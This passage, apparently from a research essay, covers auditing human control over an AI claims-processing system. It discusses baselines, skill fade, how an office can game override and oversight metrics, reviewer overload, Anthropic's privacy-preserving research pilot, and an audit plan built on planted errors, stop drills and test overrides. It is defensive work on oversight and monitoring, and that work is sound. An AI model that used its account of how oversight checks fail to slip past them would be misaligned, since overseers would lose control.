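A test can also predict that the measure and officers' reports will disagree. In period C, a measure based on final payments should show a loss of control that officers don't report until someone tells them about the automated check. Finding this pattern would be better evidence than a general correlation, because few other explanations predict it.

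| Test | What passing would support | Has a published log measure passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The calculation matches its definition | Some have, mostly in games and small artificial workflows |
| Planted errors | The score predicts whether people catch mistakes | Not in a working deployment |
| Stop and takeover drills | The score predicts whether people can regain control | No |
| Interviews and surveys | The score matches what people experienced | Only in the laboratory, for the human share |

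### Which baseline

Even a valid measure shows a loss only when we compare it with a baseline. Suppose officers working with the AI now decide 90% of claims correctly. This figure and those below are invented, and in practice the third would be an estimate.

| Baseline | Correct decisions | Change to today's 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter, with the AI | 92% | −2 points |
| Before the AI | 85% | +5 points |
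| Today, if the office had never adopted AI | 87% | +3 points |
| Today, with the AI switched off | 70% | +20 points |

The last row shows how fading skills can distort an estimate of how much the AI helps. Officers decided 85% of claims correctly before the AI was introduced and now decide 70% correctly without it, so the AI seems to add 20 points. If their unaided accuracy fell to 60%, it would seem to add 30. An office that tested its AI by switching it off for a day would therefore find a larger benefit as its staff lost skill. This comparison is useful for planning for outages, but it needs to be read alongside officers' accuracy before the AI.

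Newly gained abilities create the opposite problem. Anthropic reports that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks with Claude Code. A claims officer who could never program might now write a tool that compares repair bills across garages. She has gained an option compared with the time before AI, but not compared with last quarter. If the office measures attainment with a list of goals written before it adopted AI, it will miss this gain, and it will also miss the loss if it later withdraws the AI. The list should therefore have a fixed part for comparisons over time and a separate part for new goals.

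Comparing only with the previous quarter can hide a slow decline. If the office investigates only drops of 3 points or more, accuracy could fall by 2 points each quarter, or 16 points in two years, without an investigation.

The best comparison for judging what the AI caused is the same office without AI, which nobody can observe. That office might have bought other software or trained its staff differently. Teams that get the AI later can serve as a comparison until they get it, and work that doesn't involve AI can also serve as one. In January 2025, the reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied approved code from AI agents 7 percentage points less often than code from people in the same projects. In June, they approved it 10 points more often. The approval rate for AI code had risen by about 8 points since January, but by 17 points relative to human code. The 17-point rise is a better guide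 to a change in trust only if the quality of the human code stayed the same.

### How an office could game the measures

Once a score affects budgets or careers, people try to raise it. Jacobs and Wallach describe schools that manipulated their scores and teachers who taught to the test after districts began using test-based ratings in employment decisions. An office under pressure to prove human control could do similar things, sometimes with good intentions.

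Suppose managers required every officer to override at least 10% of recommendations. In period B, this would raise realised influence from 0.24 to 0.47 bits per claim. Officers could meet the quota by overriding recommendations on tiny claims, where nobody would mind, and the office would appear to have recovered much of its lost influence.

| Way to raise the score | Measure it corrupts | Check |
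|---|---|---|
| Require a click on every claim | Rate of human involvement, number of approvals | Does the catch rate for planted errors rise? |
| Add a minimum waiting time before approval | Approval latency | Do officers open the documents during the wait? |
| Add meaningless options, such as letter templates | Channel capacity, number of reachable outcomes | Does the score rise when only the decision and the amount paid count? |
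| Set a quota for overrides | Override rate, realised influence, human share | Do officers override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and do the overrides still stand after 30 days? |

Mandatory clicks may make a system less safe as well as inflate a score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety can peak when an agent sends only some of its actions to a human reviewer. Every extra request uses up the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve automatically. An office that raised human involvement from 50% to 100% of claims could therefore catch fewer errors.

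The checks can also be gamed, for example by a manager who plants only obvious errors. Someone who isn't judged on the results should choose which errors to plant and when to hold the drills.

### Control outside the log, and behind the average

Some people who control a workflow never appear in its log. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single decisions from systemic oversight, in which developers watch trends and redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An audit based only on overrides would miss a weekly meeting that changes the AI's fraud threshold. The office should list everyone who can change a decision, including managers and appeal panels, and record what they changed.

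The list is harder to complete when other companies' systems are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal claims pipeline as an example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent. If a garage's agent negotiates the repair price or a bank's agent releases the money, the insurer can no longer inspect or stop everything that affects the outcome. It would need those companies to agree to share their records and honour its stop requests.

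An average can also hide a loss of control over some decisions. The ICO describes automated recruitment in which a hiring manager carefully considers the successful candidates but rubber-stamps the rejection of low scorers. It regards those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a manager clicked the button. In an insurance claims office, staff might catch 80% of wrong approvals, which cost the insurer money, but only 20% of wrong refusals. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 50%, and most of the undetected errors would harm claimants. The office should publish separate results for approvals and refusals, for each kind of claim, and for junior and senior staff.

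Detailed results conflict with privacy. A catch rate for the two junior officers on the fraud desk is almost a personal performance record, and officers who expect managers to use it against them may behave differently during the audit. An outside auditor could keep the individual results and give managers only figures for larger groups, after checking that these figures don't hide a serious loss of control in a smaller group.

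### Who holds the data: Anthropic's pilot

Outside researchers rarely get access to company logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to provide it. Three groups designed their own studies: METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

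The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software grouped the answers and dropped groups that were too small. Staff then checked the groups for privacy and other risks. The researchers received descriptions and counts, and never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say over the conclusions.

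The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, and that over half of conversations involved delegating tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Measures of control need a check like the one METR ran on its time estimates. METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take without AI, then compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. No comparable set of known answers exists for who was in charge of a conversation.

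Because of the privacy protections, nobody can read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question has put them in the wrong category. The researchers therefore tried their questions on a public collection of chats first, but it contained more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected faulty wording. It also warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, so a question about lost control would need "none" as a possible answer.

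An earlier validation found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their topic category. But nobody had validated Claude's judgements about its own behaviour or users' feelings, which are closer to judgements about control.

The results seem to protect users' privacy well. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from them and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This will protect users better but also remove more of the small groups in which a loss of control might be concentrated.

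The pilot's data couldn't have supported an audit of a claims office because it covered only consumer accounts, not business plans or products that other companies build on Claude. Each study also drew a new random sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same people over time. For other companies' products, Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. The insurer has records of payments and appeals, its software supplier may have records of clicks, and only the claims officers know what they wanted. An auditor working inside the insurer could combine this information. Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for their highest level of assurance, where an independent assessor runs the tests in the company's own environment.

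### An audit plan for the claims office

The plan assumes 1,000 claims per period, as before. For each claim, the office logs the recommendation, whether the officer could see it, how likely the software was to hide it, the officer's decision and reason, the software version, and the outcome after 30 days. It also logs later reversals with the name of the person or program that made them, options the AI discarded, and changes to rules or thresholds.

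In each period, the office adds these tests:

- The software hides its recommendation on a random 100 claims.
- On another random 50, officers record the outcome they want before they see the recommendation.
- Officers receive 100 closed claims with known answers, mixed in with their normal work. Half come with a wrong recommendation and half with a right one, and nothing they decide on these files reaches a claimant.
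- The auditor sends 299 test overrides through a copy of the software.
- On randomly chosen dates, the office holds one stop drill and one afternoon without the AI.

The auditor keeps some of the closed claims in the set secret and reuses them each year with different officers, so that the difficulty stays the same. If enough files survive from before the AI was introduced, the set should include some of them. The officers' original accuracy on those files can then serve as a baseline.

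The office reports five results together: how many test overrides stood, how often officers disagreed with hidden and visible recommendations, how often they got the outcome they had wanted, their catch and false-alarm rates, and their accuracy without the AI. It sets the criteria for a loss of control before it sees any of these results. The following thresholds are examples.

| Result compared with the baseline | Verdict |
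|---|---|
| More than 5% of test overrides fail, or the stop drill misses its deadline | Loss of options |
| Officers disagree with 20% of hidden recommendations but only 4% of visible ones, and their catch rate has fallen by at least 20 points | Loss of influence through harmful deference |
| Officers get the outcome they wanted at least 10 points less often, and a week later still prefer it | Loss of attainment |
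| Accuracy without the AI has fallen by at least 10 points | Loss of skill, even if accuracy with the AI has risen |
| Overrides have fallen to 4%, but officers also disagree with only 4% of hidden recommendations, and their catch rate and unaided accuracy are unchanged | No loss found; the AI has probably improved |
| Officers disagree with 20% of hidden recommendations and 4% of visible ones, but their catch rate is unchanged | More reliance on the AI, but no loss unless it makes errors of a kind the tests leave out |

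A fall in overrides or realised influence is therefore a reason to check the other results, but it never establishes a loss of control by itself. The office also shouldn't combine the results into one score, because a gain in accuracy could then offset a broken stop button.

With 50 planted errors per period, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% is barely distinguishable from chance. Smaller changes would take several periods to confirm. If a stop drill fails, however, the office should repair the fault and repeat the drill immediately. It should also rerun all the tests after a major change to the AI, because officers who could catch the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

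After a year, the auditor could test the log measures by checking whether officers whose realised influence had fallen also caught fewer planted errors. With ten officers, this test could detect only a very strong relationship, so several offices would have to run the same tests and pool their results.
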